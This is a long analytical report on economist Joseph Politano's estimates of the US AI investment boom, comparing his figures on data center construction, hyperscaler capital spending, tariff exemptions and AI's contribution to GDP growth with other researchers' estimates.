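# Joseph Politano on whether the AI investment boom can last and what a bust would mean

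## What Politano counts as AI investment, and how it compares with past booms

Joseph Politano is an economic analyst and data journalist who writes Apricitas Economics, a newsletter of charts and commentary on the US economy. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, American technology companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, large buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Politano has tracked that spending through official statistics since at least October 2024. His figures bear on whether the companies can keep spending like this and what would happen to the US economy if they stopped.

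Politano has a degree in economics and political science from George Washington University, and he has worked as a Peace Corps volunteer and at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that publishes US employment and inflation figures, according to NMHC's *Joseph Politano*. *Business journalists embrace Substack as a full-time platform* reports that his newsletter has since become his full-time job. By February 2026 it had more than 75,000 subscribers. That month he published *America's $1T AI Gamble*, his fullest count of AI investment. The archive page of Politano (2026) shows five later posts up to October 25, none of which updates that count.

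A hyperscaler is a company that runs data centers on the largest scale. In this report, the term means Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta unless otherwise noted. Capital expenditure, or capex, is a company's worldwide spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Fixed investment is the national accounts' measure of spending within the US on structures, equipment and software. An annualized figure is what a month's or quarter's amount would come to over a full year at the same pace. "AI-related investment" means Politano's total of US spending on data center construction, computers and software, some of which is unrelated to AI. A pullback is a cut in that investment, and a bust is a pullback deep enough to leave assets worth far less than they cost.

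### Data center construction

Data center construction is the smallest part of Politano's count, but it appears in all his posts on the subject. The Census Bureau estimates this spending every month. In October 2024, Apricitas' *The AI Investment Boom* put it at $28.6 billion a year, up 57% in twelve months and about as much as the country spent on building restaurants, bars and shops combined. A year later, Apricitas' *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom* put it above $41 billion, nearly as much as spending on office buildings. By February 2026, it had risen only to just over $42 billion, and Politano noted that growth had slowed over the previous six months (Apricitas, 2026).

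Spending on data center construction then picked up again. In mid-2026 Politano reported an annual rate of nearly $51 billion, 28% higher than a year before, according to Traders Union's *U.S. data center construction soars to record $51 billion a year*. Traders Union is a weak source on its own, but *Centers of Attention* (Frazier, 2026) gives the Census figure for April 2026 as $50.7 billion, which confirms the number and shows which month it is for.

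Politano's February statement that construction was up more than 300% since ChatGPT's launch looks like a slip. His figures from October 2024 and mid-2026 both imply a starting rate of $13 billion to $14 billion, and $42 billion is about three times that, a rise of a little over 200%.

The latest figure is much higher. Peck's *Data center boom stays red-hot* (2026) reports $105.2 billion for October 2026, up 93.9% in a year. That is about double the figure first reported for April, but some of the jump comes from revisions to earlier data. A 93.9% rise implies that the Census Bureau now puts October 2025 at about $54 billion, well above the $42 billion that Politano took from the same series in February. EconoTimes' *U.S. Data-Center Construction Spending Reaches Record Annualized $105.2 Billion* (2026) gives a rise of $49.7 billion since the start of 2026, which implies a starting rate of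 about $55 billion, more than the bureau first reported for April.

The acceleration is still steep. Peck quotes Anirban Basu, the chief economist of a construction trade association, who told reporters that the rate had risen by at least 8% in each of the past five months. Five monthly rises of 8% compound to 47%, so the rate in May was at most about $72 billion on the revised data. Politano's February remark about slowing growth fitted the data he had, but it no longer describes the boom. His older figures should not go on the same chart as the new ones.

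The Census figure of $105 billion covers only part of what data centers cost. It includes cooling systems and built-in electrical equipment but not servers and racks, according to Wolf Street's *Construction Spending on Data Centers, Factories, Powerplants, and Office Buildings* (2026). *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution by the finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), estimates that a typical 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the facility, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. Construction spending therefore leaves out about two-thirds of the investment in such a campus.

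### The $1 trillion total

Politano's February total therefore adds two much larger items from the national accounts, computers and software. The dollar amounts below are his, and he gives each as "more than" the figure shown. The shares are calculated from those amounts and his statement that the total is roughly 3.5% of GDP.

| Part of the total | Annualized spending | Share of the total | Share of GDP |
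|---|---|---|---|
| Data center construction | $42 billion | 4% | 0.1% |
| Computers and related equipment | $270 billion | 25% | 0.9% |
| Software | $750 billion | 71% | 2.5% |
| All three | $1,062 billion | 100% | 3.5% |

The sum is a little rough, because Politano adjusts the computer figure for inflation but does not say whether he adjusts the other two. Software makes up about 70% of the "AI gamble", while the buildings and machines most people associate with an AI investment boom come to about 1% of GDP.

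Politano thinks the $1 trillion total is, if anything, too low. In the February Apricitas post, he says official statistics have trouble with computer parts and fail to capture all software development. Data centers buy large quantities of components that do not arrive as finished computers. The software problem long predates AI, because software that a company writes for its own use has no sale price to record. The total also excludes investment in electricity generation, which was running near $110 billion a year, though Politano attributes some of its growth to data centers.

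A stronger objection is that the $750 billion includes software spending unrelated to AI. American companies spent heavily on payroll systems, databases, games and other software long before ChatGPT, and they would keep doing so if AI vanished. Politano writes that an "increasingly large share" of software investment goes into training, deploying and integrating AI, which is surely right, but he doesn't give a number for that share. Without one, $750 billion is only an upper limit on AI software spending, and the actual amount may be much lower.

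Computers raise the same problem in a milder form. In October 2025 Politano acknowledged in Apricitas that it was hard to know how much of the spending on computers and data centers was due to AI, because the same machines also handle video streaming, cloud storage and data management. He therefore looked at the technology companies' own holdings of property, plant and equipment, which had grown by more than $180 billion over the previous year, over three times the pace of 2023. By February 2026 the yearly increase was $215 billion and the holdings stood at nearly $700 billion, more than double their level before ChatGPT. These figures are net of depreciation (the loss of an asset's value as it wears out or becomes obsolete). Because computers lose value quickly, the companies must have bought considerably more than the increases show.

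Other researchers subtract the investment that would have happened anyway. Epoch AI, a research group, extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending as a share of GDP and attributes only the spending above it to AI. We can make a cruder estimate from Politano's own numbers. He reports that real computer investment has risen 77% since ChatGPT's launch, which implies an increase of about $117 billion from about $153 billion. Adding the roughly $28 billion increase in construction brings the growth in physical investment since ChatGPT to around $145 billion a year, or half a percent of GDP, which is a seventh of the headline figure. This estimate is probably too low, since some of the older spending has presumably shifted to AI.

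Federal Reserve economists used a third method in *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*. They built their estimate from individual data center plans, allowing for the share that developers abandon and the time between plan, start and completion, and checked that the method reproduced recent figures in the national accounts. Their mean forecast for the second quarter of 2026 was $370 billion annualized, or about 1.2% of GDP. This is close to Politano's $312 billion for buildings and computers at the start of the year, so his count of physical investment looks sound, and the remaining doubt is about software.

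### Why hyperscaler capex does not go on top

Politano also reports what the companies say they spend. In the February post, he puts the four hyperscalers' capex at $370 billion in 2025 and writes that it "will comfortably exceed $600B" in 2026, including $175–185 billion from Alphabet, more than $115 billion from Meta and $200 billion from Amazon. Adding these sums to the $1 trillion would be a mistake.

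That would count the same machines twice. When Microsoft buys servers for a site in Virginia, the purchase appears in Microsoft's capex and again in the national accounts as investment in computers. PIMCO, the investment firm, found that imports of servers and chips in the accounts had risen by $180 billion since 2023 and spending on data center structures by about $16 billion, roughly in line with what the hyperscalers reported. The overlap is incomplete because capex includes data centers in Ireland or Singapore, which US fixed investment leaves out, and fixed investment includes the computers that banks, hospitals and universities buy.

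Capex totals also vary with the list of companies. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, count $380 billion in 2025 for the five largest US technology firms, with a forecast of roughly double that for 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh adds Oracle to Politano's four companies and gets more than $400 billion for 2025, up from about $97 billion in 2020, and over $800 billion for 2026. Oracle is too small to explain the whole gap between his 2026 figure and Politano's $600 billion. Politano's figure dates from February and Van Nieuwerburgh's from September, and Politano had called his a minimum.

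### A break with the 2010s, mostly in one country

Politano finds the spending striking partly because of who is doing it. In the October 2024 Apricitas post, he discusses Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. Instagram had 13 employees and WhatsApp had 55, and neither owned much beyond office space and programmers' workstations. The industry's future seemed to be companies worth billions with almost no physical assets. Computer investment across American business was close to flat for most of that decade. But in the first half of 2024 alone, Meta, formerly Facebook, had capex of $15.2 billion, much of it for computing hardware.

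The change coincided with a halt in hiring. By Politano's count, technology companies cut about 20,000 jobs in the year to early 2026 while adding to their physical assets at the fastest rate on record.

He also calls the boom "almost uniquely American". Computer investment in Canada and the UK was still below its 2022 highs when he wrote in February, and he saw no rapid acceleration in the EU or Japan. China came closest, with investment in software and information technology up 20% in a year, from a much lower base. The comparison is based on where companies install the equipment, and Taiwan, which makes much of it, has had its own boom.

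### Is it bigger than the railroads?

Politano's boldest claim is that the AI boom is already among the largest investments in American history as a share of the economy, "dwarfing the peak" of the broadband, electricity and interstate highway build-outs and far exceeding the Manhattan and Apollo projects. His list omits railroads, which are the hardest case for that claim.

Van Nieuwerburgh has assembled figures for most of these booms. They are averages over many years, so they cannot settle a claim about peaks, but they give a minimum for each peak, because a boom's peak year is never below its average. The historical rows come from the March 2026 draft of his paper, which sets out the four episodes side by side.

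| Boom | Period | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 1865–1890, average | 2.4% |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973, average | 1.6% |
| Electrification | 1905–1925, average | 1.1% |
| Telecom and fiber | 1996–2003, average | 0.8% |
| AI, narrow count (data centers and computers) | Politano, February 2026 | 1.0% |
| AI, broad count (with software) | Politano, February 2026 | 3.5% |
| AI, physical investment only | Van Nieuwerburgh's projection, 2025–2032, average | 3.6% |

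Politano is very likely right on the broad count. Highway spending would have had to peak at more than twice its average to reach 3.5% of GDP, and electrification spending at more than three times its average. Even railroad spending averaged less than 3.5%, though it might have come close in a peak year.

The claim fails on the narrow count. At 1% of GDP, AI investment in early 2026 was below the average for highways and slightly below the average for electrification, and therefore below their peaks. Whether it exceeded broadband is uncertain at best. Van Nieuwerburgh's later version raises the telecom average to 1.10% and puts railroads at 2.24% for 1870–1890, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). The narrow count is fairer for historical comparison, because nobody includes the nineteenth-century equivalent of software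 in the cost of a railroad. AI exceeds the highways in Politano's comparison only because he includes $750 billion of software, the part whose connection with AI is least certain.

The narrow share has grown since February, though. Construction has risen steeply, and the hyperscalers planned to spend at least $230 billion more in 2026 than in 2025. If most of the increase went to American sites, spending on buildings and computers would by now be around 1.6% of GDP, matching the highway average. Politano's claim may therefore have become true since he made it.

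Van Nieuwerburgh's percentage is similar to Politano's only by coincidence; he calculates it very differently. He leaves out software and starts from the cost of a campus, about $41 billion per gigawatt of capacity, and a pipeline of projects. He expects 183 gigawatts of that pipeline to open by 2032 and another 118 gigawatts later. This gives $10.3 trillion of investment over 2025–2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year, which would exceed every boom in the table, including railroads.

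The total is a projection and is sensitive to its assumptions. In March the same exercise gave $8.2 trillion and 2.8% of GDP. His central case assumes that developers will never finish a further 227 gigawatts of projects, and a different assumption would move the total by trillions. The historical figures are also uncertain. In an October interview for Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026), Van Nieuwerburgh said that he had put them together on different bases and that the railroad number may be too low, because it excludes locomotives and rolling stock, as EconoTimes reports. That exclusion makes AI investment look larger by comparison, because the AI figure includes servers, which are comparable to rolling stock and account for most of the cost.

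His average is also far above what companies were spending when Politano made his count. Spread evenly, $10.3 trillion is about $1.3 trillion a year, four times February's annual rate of $312 billion in spending on American data centers and computers of every kind.

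## Whether the big technology companies can keep spending

Politano called the boom a gamble in February 2026 because the companies were spending far more on AI than it earned them. He wrote in Apricitas that their earnings had recovered from the lows of 2022 and 2023 but were "vastly outmatched" by the growth in AI investment. He noted that the hardware depreciates rapidly, which leaves less time to earn the money back. He also warned that some backers could lose money even if AI succeeds. Microsoft, Google or Anthropic could lose their customers to a competitor with a better model.

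He also saw reasons for the spending to continue. Most AI companies had other profitable businesses, and investors were eager to give them more money at very high valuations. About 18% of American firms used AI in their business functions, and as many as 30% in some sectors and among the largest firms. New models could "semi-reliably" finish software tasks that take a person six hours, and the length of the tasks they could manage was doubling roughly every seven months. He concluded that the boom "shows no signs of slowing down".

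The big technology companies' capital spending didn't slow down. The four hyperscalers spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026). Their plans for the full year add up to $720–740 billion, at least a fifth above Politano's minimum of $600 billion. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

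None of the four companies has published a spending figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. Wachter and Wachter's estimates for the four, based on the companies' contracts, leases and capacity targets, add up to $985 billion.

Politano's trend in model abilities has held up too. If models could handle six-hour jobs in February and that length doubled every seven months, it would reach about 16 hours by December. The leading models now handle programming jobs longer than a working day. Adoption figures are harder to update, but Amazon's customers are clearly using more AI. Amazon (2026) reports that Fortune 500 companies spend nearly seven times as much on Bedrock, its service for running AI models, as they did a year ago.

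### From spare cash to outside money

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capex. By Fitzgerald's count, the four hyperscalers' combined free cash flow fell to $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209.1 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion in cash that quarter, and it spent $51.4 billion on capex. Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that the company sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares and bought back no stock. Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that Alphabet had announced an $84.8 billion share sale in June, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway.

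Some of Alphabet's shortfall is due to timing. Inventory, unpaid customer bills, taxes and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion of cash in the third quarter, and without them free cash flow would have been about $8 billion. But Alphabet's plan for 2026 requires another $63–73 billion of capex in the fourth quarter, which is more than the third quarter's operating cash flow even with the $17.4 billion added back.

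Politano was right that these companies can raise money from investors, but investors have become less patient since he wrote. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% after its results, their worst day in the company's history, and Amazon's fell about 7%, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Microsoft's rose about 4%. Alphabet's investors also worried about search advertising, the profitable older business that is supposed to pay for AI. Search revenue growth slowed to 12%, from 17% the quarter before.

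The gap will probably widen in 2027. If the four companies spend $1 trillion, they will need at least $200 billion more in operating cash flow than over the past year to keep their combined free cash flow from falling below zero. Amazon's operating cash flow grew by $38 billion over the past year, which was a good year. The companies are among the most valuable in the world, so they can cover a gap of that size for a while by borrowing and selling shares. But Politano's argument that they could fund the spending from their other businesses has become much weaker.

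Alphabet would also find it hard to stop spending quickly. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. These commitments total $1.08 trillion, extend past 2031, and include energy and inventory as well as buildings and servers.

### Is revenue catching up?

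Revenue from cloud computing, the business of renting out data centers, is growing very fast. The table compares each company's capex with its cloud growth. Microsoft's capex growth is calculated from the total for the four companies.

| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 | Change in a year | Cloud revenue growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | +39% |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | +114% | More than doubled |
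| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | About +30% | +48% |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | None reported |

Demand still looks strong. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts that it exceeds supply, and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had its fastest growth in nearly five years. Across whole companies, however, capital spending is still growing far faster than revenue. Alphabet's total revenue rose 25% while its capital spending more than doubled, to 40% of revenue from 23% a year earlier.

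AWS is the best evidence that the spending can pay off. Its quarterly operating profit rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion in a year, an extra $26 billion at an annual rate. Amazon's net spending on property and equipment in the year before that was about $116 billion, so the extra profit equals a 22% return. That figure overstates the return, since some of the profit would have come anyway and the newest equipment has barely begun to depreciate. Amazon has since spent another $211 billion.

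Part of the cloud demand comes from AI developers that Politano listed among the companies still waiting for revenue to catch up. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 capex partly on commitments by OpenAI to use 2 gigawatts of computing capacity built on Amazon's chips and by Anthropic to use 5. Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic. AWS has $578 billion of unfilled orders, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese report on Amazon's earnings call. AI developers can pay for their orders only if they earn or raise enough money.

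### How long the hardware lasts

How much the companies must earn depends heavily on how long the equipment stays useful. The following is an illustration and not Politano's own calculation. Suppose the hyperscalers invest $600 billion and want it back with a 10% annual return, in equal yearly amounts. The amount needed each year is

$600 billion × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where r is the return and n is the number of years the assets last.

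| Asset life | Return | Needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 10% | $112 billion |
| 6 years | 10% | $138 billion |
| 5 years | 10% | $158 billion |
| 4 years | 15% | $210 billion |

The companies must have these amounts left after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. The amounts also cover only one year's investment. If the companies spent $600 billion every year on assets that last five years, they would need about $790 billion a year by the fifth year.

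Alphabet depreciates servers and networking equipment, which account for about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure, over about six years. It depreciates data centers over 7 to 40 years. The last row assumes a four-year life and a 15% return, as Wachter and Wachter do, which nearly doubles the burden compared with eight years at 10%. Nobody yet knows how long the current generation of AI chips will stay useful.

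Capital spending reduces profits only gradually, as the assets depreciate. Alphabet's capital spending rose 114% in a year, but its depreciation rose 49%, to $8.4 billion a quarter. A year of spending on servers and networking alone, at the third-quarter rate, would eventually add about $5.6 billion to that quarterly charge. Today's profits are therefore little guide to whether the recent investment will pay off.

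### What AI has to deliver

Wachter and Wachter ask how productive AI must become to justify the forecast investment. In their model a company adds equipment until the last unit earns just enough to cover its depreciation and the return investors require. The amount of equipment worth owning then rises in proportion to productivity, so a surge in investment implies that companies believe productivity has jumped.

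The calculation is short. The five largest spenders, which are the four hyperscalers and Oracle, had capex of $155 billion in 2022. If a quarter of their equipment wore out each year and they were only replacing it, they owned $620 billion worth. Their actual and forecast capex for 2024–2027 comes to $2,452 billion. The productivity multiple that makes this investment break even is

(2,452 ÷ 620 + 1 − 0.25) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7

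The AI sector's productivity must therefore rise to about 2.7 times its earlier level. In the model, the sector's output grows from about $870 billion a year to $2.34 trillion once the companies have installed the equipment. The increase of about $1.5 trillion a year is many times what the cloud businesses have added so far.

The result doesn't depend much on the uncertain 2027 estimate, since the multiple would be about 2.4 even if capex stayed at its 2026 level. But it does depend on the companies being right, because the model only infers what managers must believe. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the managers may be caught in a bubble, as telecom companies were when they laid too much fiber in the late 1990s. In that case, the investments would lose money, share prices would fall and some companies might go bankrupt.

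They also discuss a version of Politano's worry about rival models. In a race where the winner takes most of the market, each company may invest as if it will win, and the companies together may build more than the market can support. Repeating the calculation as though each company expected to be the sole survivor still gives a required multiple of 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet and 3.6 for Microsoft.

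Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, predicted on the earnings call that there would be six to eight comparable leading models within two or three years, and that most businesses would use several. Amazon already sells access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot, SpaceX's AI division and Z.ai, so it can earn money whichever of them customers prefer. That reduces the danger Politano described for companies that rent out computers, but it increases the danger for those that make models, because similar products tend to compete on price. Meta looks more exposed than Amazon. It told investors that Muse, its AI agent, is very expensive to run and will become profitable only after it becomes much more efficient and its revenue grows.

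### Electricity and components

Politano identifies electricity, as well as money, as a limit. In Apricitas' *America's Electricity Gap*, he reports that US power consumption rose more in two years than in the previous 15 combined, and that supply still fell short. Federal forecasters expected generation to grow another 4.6% over the following two years, which he thought was too little to close the gap or stop prices from rising. He doesn't blame AI alone, since factories, electric cars and heating also need power. But most major technology companies have decided to fund their own grid capacity, which he takes as a sign of how much they need it.

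Scarce electricity is more likely to delay spending than to end it. The delay still costs the companies money, because a server left without power for a year loses a year of its short useful life.

Components are scarce as well. Computers almost always get cheaper over time, but in February Politano found their prices rising faster than at any time on record except during the pandemic-era chip shortage. Memory prices had more than tripled in a year. The memory shortage was still raising laptop prices in August, according to *President Trump’s Love of Tariffs Comes Into Conflict* (Yildirim, 2026). Some of the growth in capital spending therefore reflects higher prices rather than more computing power.

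Import data also suggest that prices have risen, though less clearly. The number of computer processing units imported from Mexico fell 9% between 2019 and 2025 while their average value rose three and a half times, according to CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade association that opposes tariffs on these machines. A modern AI server does far more than one from 2019, so the increase in value isn't purely inflation.

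### The tariff exemption

The companies' spending depends most directly on politics through the tariff exemption for computers. When President Trump imposed tariffs on most imports in April 2025, his administration exempted computers and their parts. It described the exemption as temporary, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised electronics tariffs "in a month or two", but they didn't come. By October the exemption covered $34 billion of imports a month and was the largest in the trade war, Politano wrote in Apricitas.

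Politano estimated that the tariff exemption had saved importers about $8.9 billion in duties so far that year at the 10% baseline rate, or $19.2 billion at the rates then in force for each country. He argued that the boom "would simply be impossible" if technology companies faced the tariffs that carmakers and homebuilders pay.

His own figures don't support that. The two estimates equal 2.4% and 5.2% of the hyperscalers' $370 billion of capex in 2025. The comparison is rough because the duties cover only part of the year, while the capex covers the full year and includes spending abroad. Other companies also import computers.

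The tariffs look more serious over a full year. Imports of data center computers and parts were about $302 billion a year when Politano wrote. A 10% tariff on them would have cost $30 billion. The country-specific rates, which average about 22% if both of his estimates cover the same goods, would have cost about $65 billion, or 18% of the hyperscalers' capex. That would surely have led to some cancellations. But even a 50% tariff, the rate he cites for aluminum and kitchen cabinets, would have cost $151 billion, less than the $209 billion of free cash flow the hyperscalers had at the time.

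CCIA, an industry lobby group, expects a tariff to hinder data center construction but not make it impossible. It calculates that a 25% tariff would act as a 15.6% tax on building a data center, assuming that 78% of the cost is computing equipment and 80% of that equipment is imported. Its June analysis found that companies would cancel, postpone or move abroad about a fifth of planned capacity, according to The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026). CCIA has little reason to understate the harm, because its members include companies that would pay the tariff.

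The exemption matters more now than when Politano wrote, because the companies have less spare cash. A 15.6% tax on $730 billion of capex would come to $114 billion. The actual bill would be smaller, since some of the capex goes abroad or into warehouses, but it could easily use up the $62 billion of free cash flow the four companies have left.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind Trump's broadest tariffs did not authorize them. The ruling removed the tariffs from which computers had originally been exempt. The administration can still impose tariffs under other laws, and computers now depend on exemptions under two of them.

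Section 232 allows tariffs on national security grounds, and in January 2026 Trump used it to impose a 25% tariff on a narrow range of advanced chips, with an exception for US data centers. According to Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, importers paid little or no tariff on the $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the country in the first half of the year. A Commerce Department review of the exception was due on July 1 but had not been published by late August. In late October, CCIA described the exception as still under review.

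Politano had suggested two ways the exemption might end. The government could tax electronics according to the value of the chips inside them, which would be very hard to administer. He thought it would more likely announce extremely high tariffs and then excuse any company that invests in the US, which in practice would exempt everything important. In September 2026 Lutnick said the government wanted something much like the second option, a broad chip tariff that would spare companies committing to US manufacturing, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

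The other law is Section 301, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign trade practices. On November 25 the US Trade Representative proposed tariffs on Taiwan of up to 15%, with an alternative of up to 25%, and again excluded computers and servers, as 三立新聞網's *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記* reports. The exclusions also cover processors, memory and networking equipment, according to *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (羅, 2026). Power supplies, batteries, fans and heat exchangers would be exempt only for use in civil aircraft. A complete AI server would therefore be exempt from the new tariff, but its power and cooling parts would not be if shipped separately. The public can comment on the proposal until January 5, 2027, and hearings begin on January 25.

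## How much of US growth comes from AI spending

Most of the computers in American data centers come from abroad, so AI spending adds much less to US growth than the $1 trillion total suggests. Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of everything a country produces in a given period. Statisticians usually calculate it by adding up spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

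Suppose a company pays $100 for a server, and $80 of that goes to foreign parts and assembly. Investment rises by $100 and imports rise by $80, so GDP rises by $20, the part Americans produced. If the whole server came from abroad, investment and imports would both rise by $100 and GDP would stay the same.

Imports do not reduce American output. Statisticians subtract them from GDP only because investment and the other kinds of spending already include foreign goods. An imported server doesn't lower GDP as long as the accounts record both the purchase and the import. If the server sits in a warehouse first, it counts as inventory, which is also part of investment.

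A contribution to growth is the number of percentage points that one kind of spending adds to the GDP growth rate. It is roughly the spending's share of GDP times its own growth rate, so spending that makes up 1% of GDP and grows 40% in a year contributes 0.4 points. Because the contribution depends on how much spending increases, companies that spent the same $1 trillion every year would add nothing to growth after the first year.

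### Politano's three figures

Politano has published three figures for AI's contribution to US growth, and each measures something different. In October 2025, he wrote in Apricitas that computer and software investment, before subtracting imports, had contributed 0.71 percentage points to annualized growth of 3.8% in the second quarter of that year. In February 2026, he put AI investment net of imports at 0.3 points of the 4.4% growth in the third quarter of 2025. He also reported that the computing infrastructure industry, which runs the data centers, had contributed 0.57 points to that growth.

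The industry figure comes from another way of calculating GDP, which adds up what each industry produces beyond the inputs it buys. Adding 0.3 and 0.57 could count the same activity twice. For example, if a company rents computers from Amazon to develop its own software, the rent counts toward software investment in the spending figures and toward Amazon's output in the industry figure.

The 0.71 and 0.3 figures are for different quarters, so the drop between them doesn't show the effect of imports either. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga report that computers and software added 5.5 points to the growth of private fixed investment in the second quarter but only 2.3 in the third, as software growth slowed from 27% to 3%. Politano's first figure would probably have fallen by more than half even if he had kept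 ignoring imports.

His emphasis changed between the two posts. In October he wrote that US growth was "increasingly driven" by AI, and he thought 0.71 was almost certainly too low, given the gaps in official data on electronic parts. He described the import boom at length but did not subtract it from the growth figure. In February he did subtract it, which made his accounting better, and concluded that AI was buoying the economy but that growth was "nowhere near entirely driven by it". The two statements are compatible, since growth can depend more on AI each year and still come mostly from other sources.

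Later that month, he put AI spending's contribution to 2025 growth at about 0.2 percentage points of the 2.2% total. "This is a big deal, but not the be-all and end-all," he told Ovide (2026) in the Washington Post's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*.

The problem with electronic parts also affects his later figures. If the import data include parts that the investment data miss, the calculation subtracts their value without having added it, so his estimates net of imports may be somewhat too low.

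### Where the rest of the money goes

In February, Politano put imports of computers, parts and peripherals at nearly $400 billion a year after inflation, well above the $270 billion businesses were investing in computers. Some of the imports are laptops for households, which count as consumption, and some are parts for American factories. Subtracting all the imports from business investment would therefore remove too much.

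Most of these imports come from Taiwan, Mexico and Malaysia. Taiwan's sales of AI-related goods to the US rose from about $25 billion a year in late 2023 to $160 billion by October 2025, mostly in large computers built for data center racks. Across all goods, the US imported almost as much from Taiwan as from China in November 2025. Computers have overtaken cars and pickup trucks as the largest American import from Mexico. Mexican factories mostly build them around Taiwanese chips, so the figures for each country understate Taiwan's role. Malaysia supplies chips and other parts.

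Taiwan's economy grew 13.72% in the first half of 2026, its strongest first half in 50 years, and its statistics agency named the AI boom as one of the causes, according to Focus Taiwan (2026).

Part of the price of an imported server pays for American design work, because Nvidia designs its chips in the US and Asian factories make them. The national accounts should record that payment as an export of services. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that the accounts may not include all of it, in which case official GDP understates what AI companies produce in the US.

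### Why other estimates differ

Much higher figures than Politano's have circulated widely. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The economy grew at an annualized 1.6% in that period, so his figure equals about 1.5 percentage points, without subtracting imports.

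Imports offset most of the increase in domestic spending on this equipment and software. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reports that since the beginning of 2024, business investment in it had risen by $172 billion a year and consumer spending on it by $29 billion, for a total of $201 billion. Imports had risen by $189 billion, leaving a net increase of $12 billion.

Furman thought that without AI, growth elsewhere might have made up about half of the loss, so he wasn't claiming that growth would have been almost zero. The estimates in this section only measure what people bought, so they can't show how much the economy would have grown without AI.

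Rubinton and Patro (2026), in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, calculated that AI-related investment accounted for 39% of growth in the first nine months of 2025. Rubinton, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, told the Washington Post that the figure was probably the maximum, because it included software, computers and research that had nothing to do with AI.

The treatment of imports matters most in the fourth quarter of 2025. TD Securities, an investment bank, estimated that AI investment added 0.7 percentage points to growth and that computer and chip imports subtracted 1.3, for a net effect of about −0.6, according to FXStreet's *US GDP*. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, estimates the contribution of software, data centers, power facilities and computers in the same quarter at 0.75 points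 before imports and 0.14 after, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*.

The two estimates of investment are almost identical, so nearly all of the disagreement is about what to subtract. TD subtracts semiconductors as well as computers. Soto and colleagues subtract only net imports of computers, peripherals and parts, and they reduce the amount because households buy some of these goods. They multiply the imports' share of GDP by

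w = capital goods ÷ (capital goods + consumer goods)

where both terms are total US imports of that type, excluding food and vehicles. If capital goods made up 60% of the total, they would subtract 60% of the computer imports. They apply the same method to exports. This is crude, since computers may not divide between businesses and households in the same way as other imports, but it is better than assuming that every imported laptop goes into a data center.

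TD's result is probably negative because some of the imported computers and chips went to households, factories or warehouses, so they weren't counted in TD's figure for AI investment. The result doesn't mean that AI made Americans produce less.

Soto and colleagues estimate that AI spending contributed 0.73 points of the 2.1% growth in the first quarter of 2026. This figure is net of trade, though it is easy to mistake for one before imports because it is so close to the previous quarter's 0.75. Axios reports that imports subtracted 0.45 points, so the contribution before imports was about 1.18 points.

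| Period | Estimate | Before imports (points) | After imports (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Furman | About 1.5 | Not given |
| Q2 2025 | Politano | 0.71 | Not given |
| Q2 2025 | Carpinelli and colleagues | Not given | 0.6 |
| Q3 2025 | Politano | Not given | 0.3 |
| Q3 2025 | Carpinelli and colleagues | Not given | 0.2 |
| Q4 2025 | TD Securities | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Q4 2025 | Soto and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.14 |
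| Q1 2026 | Soto and colleagues | 1.18 | 0.73 |

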